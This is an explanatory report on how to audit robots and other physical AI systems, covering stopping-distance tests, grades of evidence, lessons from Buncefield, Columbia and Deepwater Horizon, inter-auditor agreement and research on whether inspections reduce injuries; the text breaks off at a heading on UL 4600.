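# Audit checklists for Physical AI: what a review of a robot or autonomous machine should cover

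## What an audit of a robot or autonomous machine is

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through motors or other actuators, the parts that turn a command into movement or force. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, warehouse robots and humanoids. It is also called embodied AI, a name that Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, consider partly a marketing term because the field grew out of ordinary robotics. They place it at the overlap of two older technologies, factory arms, which have a body but little autonomy, and chatbots, which have some capacity to reason but no body. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, require at least one actuator and some autonomy. Their definition excludes software that only advises a human driver, because the driver still controls the vehicle.

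An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of a system and the organisation running it against stated criteria, by people who did not build the system. Finance and health care have long had settled methods for this. AI auditing is newer, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes it as still short of standard tools, measures and expertise.

### From sensor reading to movement

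A hypothetical but ordinary warehouse robot carries crates at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its 2D laser scanner, mounted 20 centimetres above the floor, sends out pulses of light and times their return to measure the distance in each direction. Software combines these distances with a stored map and a count of wheel turns to produce a world estimate, which covers where the robot is, what is around it and how fast those things are moving. A planner picks a route through the space marked as free in the estimate, and a controller converts the route into commands for the wheel motors. The robot moves, and the scanner takes new readings from the new position. If this loop runs ten times a second, the robot travels 15 centimetres per cycle at top speed.

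Now suppose someone parks a forklift in the aisle with its forks raised to 60 centimetres. The laser passes under the forks, so the list of distances shows a gap. The estimate marks the gap as free, the planner routes the robot through it, and the motors carry out their commands correctly until the crate hits the forks. No program has crashed, and an engineer who examined only the planner or only the motors would find nothing wrong.

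Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* explains that a model that performs well in isolation may become unsafe on real hardware because of sensor placement, delays, payload or actuator limits. An audit therefore has to cover the whole control loop. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) present *CEDAR-42001*, a method for auditing AI-controlled machines. They divide the system into seven layers, from physical movement up to human supervision, and observe that harm may appear in a different layer from the one that contains the weakness.

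### Why the loop changes auditing

A collision cannot be undone the way a bank can reverse a mistaken payment, and Alt and colleagues treat this irreversibility as the most dangerous property of Physical AI. Small error rates also add up when a machine moves all day. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*). An auditor has to ask how often mistakes occur and what happens in the second after one.

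Testing is also weaker, because developers can try a new version of a payment system on an exact copy of the data, while a warehouse robot's simulator only estimates friction, lighting and how forklift drivers behave. Researchers call the difference between simulated and actual behaviour the reality gap. If no one put raised forks into the simulator, a million simulated trips without a collision don't show whether the robot would avoid them. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that any testing before deployment can catch certain classes of failure, but that conditions shift afterwards, and that for an embodied system a shift can lead to a collision. Simulation results are still useful, but auditors also need measurements from the real site.

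A log can accurately record a robot's estimate of the world even when that estimate is wrong. After the forklift collision, the robot's log would show a clear aisle, a valid route and then a sudden jolt. To learn what was actually in the aisle, an auditor needs evidence from outside the robot's own processing, such as ceiling camera footage or a witness's account.

Robots in a fleet can also fail together. Suppose a new floor coating has a one-in-a-hundred chance of confusing a robot, and the warehouse runs 200 of them. If the robots failed independently, about two would go wrong. If they all share one model and one type of scanner, the likelier outcomes are that none goes wrong or that nearly all do. The average number of failures is the same, but a failure of nearly the whole fleet is far more likely. Inspecting 20 robots instead of five therefore gives an auditor more evidence about worn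 brakes but hardly any more about the shared model, which needs testing in more varied conditions. Withdrawing a bad model can also be slow. Alt and colleagues note that it may take physical visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while a permanent network connection to every machine creates a security risk.

### Tests, certificates, safety cases and investigations

A test produces an observation, for example that a robot stopped in 1.1 metres on a dry floor. An audit assesses whether the observations are enough to support the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and adds that an audit must state the scope and limits of its judgement. The evidence for an audit includes test results, logs, monitoring data, documentation and deployment records.

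Certification ends in a declaration that a product or organisation meets a named standard. An audit often comes before it, but the certificate covers only what the standard covers. For example, Surve and colleagues point out that conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, does not certify that a deployed machine is safe. They wrote a full set of records for an invented robot company, Meridian Robotics, and assessed it on 159 questions derived from the standard. Meridian conformed on 143. They then scored those 143 answers for evidence that the company monitored and improved the practice and coordinated it across the machine's layers. Only 49 (34%) reached their "high assurance" category, and other reasonable thresholds gave shares between 22% and 46%. Because the company is fictional, the results show that a good conformity score can coexist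 with thin evidence, but not how common this is among real companies.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on one. The developer or operator normally writes the safety case, and the auditor looks for flaws in it. For the warehouse robot, the claim might be that it stops for any obstacle in its path, and the evidence might be 5,000 successful stops in front of cardboard boxes. That evidence can be genuine and still not support the claim, because a robot that detects boxes on the floor may miss a forklift's raised forks.

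Accident investigators start from a known harm and work backwards. Surve and colleagues tried their audit questions on the public record of the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped after a collision and then pulled over with a pedestrian still beneath it. They could answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were failures to conform. They expected this, since public incident reports concentrate on what went wrong and rarely describe routine operation that was satisfactory. An auditor who reviews a machine before any crash can observe plenty of routine operation but has no known harm to show which parts of it matter.

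### Internal and external audits

An internal audit team works for the organisation that builds or runs the machine, but should not have built the machine itself. Its advantage is greater access. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which can readily be applied to robots. With black-box access, an auditor can put obstacles in front of the robot and watch how it responds. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and the company's own evaluation results. Internal teams usually have all three. Outside firms tend to get controlled access to part of this, according to Vadlamani and colleagues, and independent researchers often get only black-box access.

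External auditors are more independent than internal ones. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. An internal report goes to managers, who can act on it early or suppress it. An external report may go to a customer, a regulator or the public. In the European Union, some AI systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. But if an external audit takes place only after deployment, repairs can come late and the harm continues in the meantime.

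The value of an audit depends less on its label than on what the auditors could examine, who pays and can dismiss them, and who reads the findings. An outside firm that saw only a slide presentation and reported privately to the manufacturer gives the public less assurance than its independence suggests, and outside auditors have missed fatal defects in other industries. For machines that move, auditors also need access to the site and a working robot, with permission to load, block and stop it.

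### The four parts of an audit item

An audit item is one line of a checklist. It consists of a question, the evidence to demand, the check to perform, and the finding that counts as failure.

| Version | Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Is there an emergency stop? | The manual | Look for the button | No button |
| Strong | Does the emergency stop halt the robot within its stated stopping distance, at full load and top permitted speed? | The stated limit and its derivation; brake service records; earlier stop tests with load, speed and distance | Load the robot fully, run it at top speed on the working floor, press the stop, measure the distance travelled; repeat | Any run beyond the limit, or no stated limit |

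Almost every robot passes the weak version. The strong version can fail a robot whose button works, and the physics of braking explains why. Stopping distance is the distance covered before the brakes bite plus the distance covered while they slow the machine:

d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration, which equals braking force divided by mass. Suppose the robot weighs 200 kilograms and can carry up to 400 more, and its brakes supply a constant 600 newtons after a delay of 0.2 seconds. Travelling empty at 1.5 metres per second, it slows at 3 metres per second squared and stops in about 0.68 metres. Fully loaded, it slows at 1 metre per second squared and needs about 1.43 metres to stop from the same speed. If the stated limit is 1.2 metres, the robot would pass a demonstration when empty but exceed the limit when fully loaded.

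Even the strong item covers only one button on one machine, so a remote stop needs a separate item. Meridian, the fictional company, had an independent emergency-stop chain and validated stopping distances, but its AI management system did not cover the communication network that carried stop messages to the fleet.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for any item comes in three grades. The lowest is a statement in a document, such as a stopping distance of 1.2 metres given in the manual. The middle grade is a record of what happened, such as a dated log of monthly brake tests with the load, speed and distance of each run. The highest is the auditor's own observation that it works.

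Many disappointing audits probably only review documents. The Meridian records include controls that the company had listed as implemented without any evidence that they operated, and a reader who relied on the list would have counted them as working. The source of the evidence matters as well as its grade. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends labelling company material as first-party evidence unless technical publications or independent evaluation support it. By that rule, a manufacturer's video of a perfect stop is first-party evidence, however convincing it looks.

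Direct observation also has limits. The auditor watches one robot for one afternoon, usually with advance notice, whereas good records cover a whole fleet for a year. The best evidence for brakes is a long run of records plus a witnessed test to check whether those records are reliable. Some events, such as a child running into the aisle, must not be staged, so the auditor has to rely on records and tests with dummies.

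Researchers have begun to ask each other for similar proof. *ETA* (2026), a paper on AI agents for physical tasks, sets out the minimum evidence that publications should disclose for each batch of experiments on a real robot. This includes a test of the emergency stop before the experiments and tests showing that the system blocks out-of-range commands. These disclosures are not meant to replace the manufacturer's requirements or the site's safety procedures.

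### No accepted checklist yet

As of early December 2026, no general audit checklist for Physical AI appears to have gained acceptance, at least in English- and Korean-language sources. *Physical AI Security*, a website of research notes, includes the question of what a useful one would look like among its working questions. CEDAR-42001 comes closest, but its questions derive from a management standard. In the Meridian trial, 127 of the 159 answers concerned governance and 32 concerned the layers of the machine. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 44 requirements for audits of AI robustness from 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. Their requirements are a specification for audit frameworks in general, and their effect in real audits remains unknown. Failure First's *The Problem* offers ten requirements for testing AI-controlled robots as a voluntary standard, to be used most immediately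 for self-assessment.

Industry has moved towards inspection services. FORT Robotics (2026), a safety supplier, describes the AI inspection laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA as the first accredited one designed for physical AI. FORT is a member of that laboratory, which is a vendor's service and not a public checklist. NVIDIA still calls ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification on functional safety and AI, "emerging".

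South Korea is preparing several documents. Its internet security agency, KISA, is revising its AI Security Guide to include a checklist, which may extend to physical AI, according to CNA's *South Korea to develop new security guidelines for autonomous AI agents*. 방 (2026) reports in *KISA "피지컬AI 보안모델 곧 선봬...AI기반 SECaaS 내년 시행"* that KISA also plans to release a separate security model for physical AI at the end of December. Audits have to examine more than security. 김 (2026) writes in *휴머노이드 가이드라인 마련 착수…내년 시범보급 등 확산 대응* that a Korean robotics institute and other bodies have started drafting safety guidelines and verification criteria for humanoids, ahead of a government plan to buy and distribute about 1,700 robots next year.

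The loop roughly shows what a general checklist has to include. The checklist starts with the boundary of the machine and its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds, tasks and people it is approved for. It then has to cover the sensors, the ways someone can change the software or settings, the monitors that can override the machine, the procedures of people who work with or near it, and the logs an investigator could use to reconstruct an incident.

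## What research on safety audits has found

Audits of robots are too new to have a track record, but oil depots, chemical plants, factories and hospitals have had safety audits for decades. Research on those audits has found mixed results. Before many major accidents, auditors had visited the site and missed the danger, and auditors often disagree about the same site. The best evidence of a benefit comes from government inspections, but government inspectors have legal powers that most auditors lack.

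### How audits failed before major accidents

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactuals, passages in which investigators described what could have happened differently, and used them to work out what investigators think an audit is for. They found nine kinds of failure and sorted them into four groups:

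- Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered.
- Auditors dealt inadequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed a threat while praising the site's performance.

Hutchinson and colleagues call it "failing silently" when an audit misses a threat and gives praise. This may be the most harmful of the nine, because a manager who has just read a favourable report has less reason to keep looking for threats.

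The study can show how audits fail but not how often, because audits that catch a danger in time produce no accident report and so are missing from the sample. Investigators also know that an accident followed, which makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was at the time.

Even when auditors ask about the right hazard, the corrective action that follows may not address it. TapRooT's *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?*, a blog post from a company that sells training in accident investigation, mentions research on 327 corrective actions that followed audits. Only about 16% of them, or roughly 52, had a strong connection to the hazard in the audit question. The post does not name the research, which is probably *Audit masquerade* (2024), a related paper by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae. The figure is second-hand and depends on someone's judgment of what counted as a strong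 connection. For example, an auditor might find that a warehouse robot can't detect a forklift's raised forks, and the company might update its training register instead of fixing the robot's detection.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. Shortly after three the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck. Its alarms depended on the gauge reading, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow, but it also failed. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

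Independent audits of management systems at the Buncefield site focused on whether a system was in place, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain. The audits did not test the system's quality or check whether staff used it and whether it worked.

The written systems looked respectable. The site's safety report called for a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the site replaced the high-level switch in 2004. The site also had the required list of safety-critical parts, but it was too inaccurate to guide maintenance. An auditor who asked only whether the list existed would have recorded a pass. The gauge had been sticking intermittently since August 2005, and neither the managers nor the maintenance contractors responded effectively.

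The switch could pass its test and stop protecting the tank minutes later. To test it, a worker raised a small lever, which set off the alarm circuit just as rising petrol would. The lever then had to be padlocked in a horizontal position. Without the padlock, it could drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. Even an auditor who watched the test could have missed the problem by not checking the lever afterwards.

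Buncefield was not unusual. *The process safety audit* compares it with the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in the same year. The panel that reviewed BP's American refineries concluded that audits there had mainly checked that the legally required management systems were in place. BP did not appear to have used the audits to make sure those systems delivered the desired safety performance.

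### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define probative blindness as a property of activities that give people more confidence in safety than their findings about real problems justify. The term applies only when someone carried out a specific activity at a particular time, someone intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the activity did not change the organisation's beliefs.

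Skipping an audit and ignoring a danger it found are both different failures from probative blindness. Probative blindness also depends on how a technique is used on a particular occasion, not on the technique itself. For example, a brake test may be blind only because the robot was carrying no load that day.

The third condition poses a difficulty because a sound test of a safe machine also leaves beliefs unchanged. Rae and Alexander address this by stressing that a blind activity cannot change anyone's mind. An auditor can check for blindness by asking beforehand which result would lead the company to act differently. If nobody can name one, the activity is probably blind.

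Rae and Alexander looked for the phenomenon in four well-documented cases. One was the Boeing 787, which had two serious battery failures in January 2013. Years earlier, the battery manufacturer had driven a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and had concluded that the failure would not spread to other cells. The only properly documented test of this kind was run below the battery's maximum operating temperature, on a development unit that differed from the final design. The supplier of the electrical subsystem relied on the manufacturer's figures, Boeing relied on the supplier's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Much of the four organisations' confidence therefore rested on one weak test. The resulting safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened within the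 first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such event in that time would have been less than 1 in 190,000.

The manufacturer also CT-scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, and rejected fewer than 1%. After the failures, investigators found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show either defect, so the low rejection rate was almost no evidence of the batteries' quality.

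On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested a cement barrier by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure should have stayed down if the barrier was holding, but it rose repeatedly. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" squeezing the pipe. They then ran a different version of the test on a smaller line and accepted that result, even though the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out that day and 11 people died. Rae and Alexander use the term "double dipping" for repeating a test until it gives a favourable answer.

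The third case was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 after insulating foam struck its wing. An earlier flight review had reported a 99% probability that no foam would come off the area that foam came from. The calculation left out several known cases of foam loss and treated flights with no record of foam loss as flights without any. Accident investigators later estimated a 10% chance of losing foam from that area.

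The fourth case involved audits directly. In 2009 the Australian government began paying for home insulation, and four young installers died within months. Two of the deaths were electrocutions caused by fastening reflective foil with metal staples. During the programme's first phase, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations. They were looking for fraud, so they prioritised paperwork. These audits may have worked well for detecting fraud, but they were unlikely to find an untrained installer stapling metal foil near a live cable.

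From these cases Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

- people already believe strongly that the system is safe;
- the aim has shifted from safety to compliance;
- success means finding no problems;
- managers want certainty and closure;
- the people doing the work lack the skills or resources for it;
- safety staff are separated from designers and operators;
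- it would be hard to respond to a problem if one turned up.

An audit in the week before a robot's commercial launch could easily meet most of the conditions on the list. Rae and Alexander present these as cautious hypotheses. All four cases are disasters, and the same conditions are common in organisations that have never had a disaster, so the list can't predict which audits will fail.

### Do two auditors reach the same verdict?

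If the result of an audit depends on which auditor turned up, it says little about the machine. Simple percentages of agreement exaggerate reliability, because two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two auditors agree, and p꜀ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two auditors separately judge the same item on 20 warehouse robots:

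| | Auditor B passes | Auditor B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A passes | 14 | 2 |
| Auditor A fails | 2 | 2 |

The two auditors agree on 16 of the 20 robots, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.8. Each auditor passes 80% of the robots. If they passed robots at random at that rate, both would pass a robot 64% of the time and both would fail it 4% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p꜀, is 0.68. Kappa is (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀), which is 0.12 divided by 0.32, or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions, and no standard sets a minimum for audits. When auditors give grades instead of a pass or fail, researchers use weighted kappa, which gives larger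 disagreements more weight.

Kuusisto (2000), in *Safety management systems*, tested an audit tool called D&S, which rates 30 safety activities from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). He rated six American companies, and then someone from each company rated it independently. Agreement between the two ratings, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from −0.03 to 0.47, which he considered insufficient.

At one manufacturer of sheet metal products, the personnel manager gave the top grade to all 30 activities, while Kuusisto gave it to 24. They agreed on 80% of the items, the same share as in the robot example. But kappa was zero, because someone who gave every activity the top grade without looking at the factory would have agreed with Kuusisto just as often.

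Kuusisto also audited a food manufacturer with almost 3,000 employees. He credited it with investigating near-accidents because it had written instructions for doing so, but the company's own evaluator reported that nobody investigated them. Kuusisto had spent about three hours on the audit and had seen only some of the production areas. He apparently judged the company more favorably on this point because he had seen the documents, whereas its evaluator knew what happened in practice.

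In three Finnish companies, Kuusisto and groups of students rated the same activities at the same time, using the same information, and kappa rose to between 0.36 and 0.83. Much of the disagreement in America may therefore have come from differences in what each person knew about the company, and not only from vague wording. However, people who attended the same interview can all believe the same wrong answer, so high agreement between them does not show that their ratings are correct.

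Kuusisto then developed a second tool, MISHA, with more activities and more specific criteria. It gave more reliable results than D&S when the auditor had no training, but D&S seemed more reliable when a trained expert used it. The evidence is weak because he tested MISHA in only two companies, but it suggests that detailed criteria are most useful where experience is scarce, as it will be in robot audits for some years.

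### Do audit scores predict injuries?

Audit scores can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2017) examined an audit programme in Ontario, Canada, whose checklist had 122 items in 17 groups, each covering one element of safety management. The study compared the audit results of 1,240 firms with their later workers' compensation claims.

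Scores on the checklist generally did not predict later claims, even though the checklist did well on internal measures. Its items fell into their 17 groups much as its designers had intended, and a firm that met one item in a group tended to meet the others. The usual statistic for this tendency, which has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.83 in every group. Robson and colleagues advise against treating such scores as early indicators of safety performance unless evidence supports doing so.

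A firm that documents every procedure would produce the same pattern. Its answers would be consistent because they all reflect how well it keeps documents, but its injury rate could be high or low.

Audit scores could also fail to predict injuries because firms with poor scores fixed their problems and then had fewer injuries, in which case the audit succeeded. Comparing scores with later injuries can't by itself show whether this happened or the checklist was useless. Compensation claims also reveal little about rare disasters, because most firms will never have one. Similarly, a robot fleet's record of minor bumps over a year may be a poor guide to its risk of fatally crushing someone.

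### Do injuries fall after an inspection?

To find out whether safety inspections reduce harm, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explained why this is hard. Inspectors often go to workplaces that have just had accidents, so inspected sites look more dangerous than others. Injury rates tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not anyone inspects. Inspectors also make companies keep better records, which can make injuries appear to rise. Voluntary safety schemes have another bias. The American scheme Levine discussed admitted only workplaces with injury rates below their industry's average, so its members' good records did not show that the scheme worked.

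California's safety agency had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which avoided some of these problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in the study on which the testimony was based, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. They counted compensation claims instead of using the companies' own injury logs. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The published confidence intervals are wide. They appear to be on a logarithmic scale, and correspond to a fall of roughly 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in costs. There was no sign of lost jobs or sales.

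Levine slightly overstated the study's design when he told Congress that it was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The US Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers did not know the full list from which the inspecting agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The department rated the causal evidence as moderate, although it found that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

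A later study by the same three economists used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, summarises it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study covered 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme aimed at those with high injury rates. Over four years, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result highly suggestive but not strong evidence.

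That comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the selected workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection under the programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. They also calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most.

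Together, these studies make it likely that inspections prevent some injuries, probably fewer than one in ten. How far this applies to audits is less clear. A company may fix a hazard because it fears a penalty from a government inspector, so a consultant who has a checklist but no power to enforce the law may have much less effect. The studies also measured ordinary workplace injuries in existing industries, not failures of autonomous machines.

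The evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care* describes a plan to evaluate internal audits in which trained staff from one department examine another. It argues that such audits may reveal the causes of safety problems, which death rates don't show. But if patients suffer less harm after an audit, a simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether the cause was the audit, new staff, new equipment or a return to normal after a bad year.

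A comparison group helps, but researchers still have to measure the right outcome. *Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource‐Limited Operating Rooms* reports on the introduction of a surgical safety checklist at Sahloul University Hospital in Tunisia. The share of staff who rated patient safety as acceptable or better rose from 70.7% to 82.4%, while ratings in the comparison group did not change significantly. These figures measure staff confidence, which an activity that reveals little about actual safety would also raise. *Patient safety culture in Austria and recommendations of evidence-based instruments* cites studies in which tools such as surgical checklists significantly reduced harm, and others in which they did not bring the desired improvement because hospitals had not made them part of normal work. Surgical checklists also differ from audit checklists in how often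 they are used, since a surgical team uses one during every operation, whereas an auditor may come once a year.

### The case for a checklist

Checklists are still useful, partly because memory and attention are unreliable. Allford describes two biases in auditors. They judge how likely a problem is from the sites they have visited, and they more readily notice things that are loud, bright or easy to interpret. A written list can help an auditor check a dull component they would otherwise miss. Kuusisto's results with untrained auditors suggest that checklists also make audits more consistent.

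A checklist can also give an auditor grounds to refuse approval. During Columbia's last flight, managers required engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, when they should have required proof that it was safe. Some engineers later said they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. A junior auditor with a written limit, such as a stopping distance of 1.2 metres, does not have to win that argument, because a test shows whether the robot met the limit. But the limit is no use without the authority to enforce it. The Deepwater Horizon crew had a clear criterion for the pressure test and explained the result away.

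Allford collects complaints that audit tools apply the same questions to every site, that they focus attention on tangible hazards rather than slow or hidden ones, and that managers dispute scores because their bonuses depend on them. One of the papers he cites advises companies on how to take control of an audit away from the auditors. Some companies in the process industries have responded by making audits harder to prepare for. In a survey of large multinationals that Allford describes, one company gave its sites only 24 hours' notice.

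Most of these criticisms apply to lists that ask about documents or end in a single score. They support writing better items and giving auditors time to follow up on things that are not on the list, but they don't show that an expert would do better without a list. Kuusisto found that audit tools help but that the auditor's expertise is still essential.

### Rules for writing audit items

The research supports several rules for writing a checklist's four-part items. Most of these rules come from accident cases, so they guard against failures that have already happened. No one appears to have run a trial of whether items written this way help reviewers find more dangers, which is one reason to test a checklist by incident replay.

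1. Start from a way in which someone could get hurt. "Could the robot drive into raised forks?" leads an auditor to the aisle, while "Is there an obstacle policy?" leads to a filing cabinet. The Australian auditors who were looking for fraud had started from the wrong harm.

2. Ask whether the safeguard works in the conditions of use. The item should state the load, speed, floor and temperature, because a result from easier conditions may not carry over, as the 787's nail test showed. The auditor should also inspect the machine after the test. If a technician switches the robot into a service mode to test its emergency stop, someone has to confirm that it has left that mode.

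3. Show that the check can find a fault. If an inspection station has passed 1,000 brake pads in a row, the auditor should slip in one with a known crack. A station that passes the cracked pad has told the company nothing about the other 1,000.

4. Write down the failing result before the test, along with the acceptable reasons for declaring a run invalid. The auditor then records every run, including the invalid ones. Without this rule, a robot that overshoots its stopping distance twice and meets it on the third attempt can end up with a clean record.

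5. Trace each piece of evidence to its origin. If the robot's manufacturer, the warehouse operator and the insurer all cite the same supplier's test of a laser scanner, the auditor has one test and should count it once.

6. Try out the wording on two auditors. They should judge the same robots separately, and the trial should include some robots with known defects, because kappa reveals little when nearly everything passes. Where the auditors disagree, the item's author has to find out whether they read the words differently or saw different evidence. More precise wording solves the first problem, and the second calls for a better list of evidence to demand.

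7. Report failures one by one. A total score allows 20 well-kept registers to make up for a brake that doesn't hold, and the Ontario results give little reason to trust such totals. The report should also list what the auditor did not examine, so that praise for one part of the machine does not spread to the rest.

8. Match every repair to the hazard that prompted it, and repeat the original check afterwards. If the robot failed to detect raised forks, the item stays open until it detects them, whatever training or paperwork the company has completed in the meantime. Known faults that keep coming back, like the sticking gauge at Buncefield, need a date by which the machine stops working if nobody has fixed them.

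## Which machine, which conditions and which test evidence

Before testing anything, an auditor has to write down exactly which machine the audit covers. "The warehouse robot" is too vague, because the manufacturer may have sold three hardware revisions under one name and the software may change every month. A braking test on a dry floor in one building is also poor evidence of how the robot will brake on an oily floor in another.

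The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) describes its launch approvals in similar terms. It judges whether one configuration of its driving system is ready, on a particular vehicle, for a specific use and a defined set of operating conditions. For the warehouse robot, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example entry | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Revision C; laser scanner 20 cm above the floor; brake type | Manufacturer |
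| AI model | Obstacle-detection model, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) | Model supplier |
| Software and settings | Version number; top speed of 1.5 m/s | Integrator |
| Site | Building, aisle map, floor coating, wireless network | Operator |
| Task | Carrying crates of up to 400 kg | Operator |
| Operating conditions | Dry floor; trained staff only; no forklifts parked with raised forks | Integrator and operator |

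The last column is often the hardest to fill in. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) points out that an integrator, the company that assembles bought parts into a working system, may be responsible for failures in technology it hardly controls. It gives the example of Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude models without warning, which disrupted more than 60 of its accounts. A robot that relies on a model running on a supplier's servers could stop working in the same way.

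A list of operating conditions offers little protection unless something keeps the machine within them. A human pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather, but a driverless vehicle has no pilot. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) therefore argue that the machine itself must not start outside its limits and must respond acceptably when conditions change during a trip. For the warehouse robot, the auditor should wet part of the floor and observe how the robot responds.

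Each task also needs its own evidence. In *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, Bharadhwaj (2021) suggested that robots trained by machine learning should come with a specification sheet. Human auditors would watch the robot do each task in short stretches, mark each stretch as acceptable or unacceptable, and report the share that was acceptable. In the paper's illustration, one task scores 0.87 and another 0.52, so a buyer could decide to use the robot only for the first. However, a spilled drink and a crushed hand would count equally, as one unacceptable stretch each. Bharadhwaj also acknowledged that the scheme was not yet practical.

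### When evidence still applies to another version or copy

Once the record exists, someone will want to use its evidence for a machine that differs slightly from the one recorded. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, separates two versions of this problem. One is whether a system remains the same after an update. The other is whether two systems in use at the same time, such as two copies with different settings, count as the same.

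The EU's AI Act treats an updated system as a new one that needs a new assessment if the update is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation's test is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

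Ferrario finds no explicit criterion in the Act for deciding whether two systems in use at the same time are the same system, and proposes one. Under this criterion, they are the same if they have the same function, have to meet the same requirements in their setting, and meet them to the same degree. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers airports two face-identification systems that are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Whether they are the same system depends on whether speed is one of the requirements.

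Suppose two warehouse robots run identical software, but one has its scanner mounted at 20 centimetres and the other at 60. They have the same function and requirements, yet only the second is likely to detect forks raised to 60 centimetres. By Ferrario's criterion they are different systems, and a successful fork-detection test on one is no evidence about the other. A brake test on one could still apply to the other if the brakes, weight and floor are the same.

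This suggests that auditors should decide test by test what carries over. Read strictly, Ferrario's criterion would count a robot as a different system whenever its performance improved. It also combines performance on all the requirements into one overall level, so better navigation could hide worse braking. Ferrario offers the criterion as a way of thinking about audits, not as a tested procedure.

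Under EU medical-device law, a manufacturer may reuse clinical data from another device if it can demonstrate that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar and has adequate access to the other device's data. A robot manufacturer that wants to reuse test evidence could likewise list the features each old test depended on and show that none of them has changed.

### UL 4600

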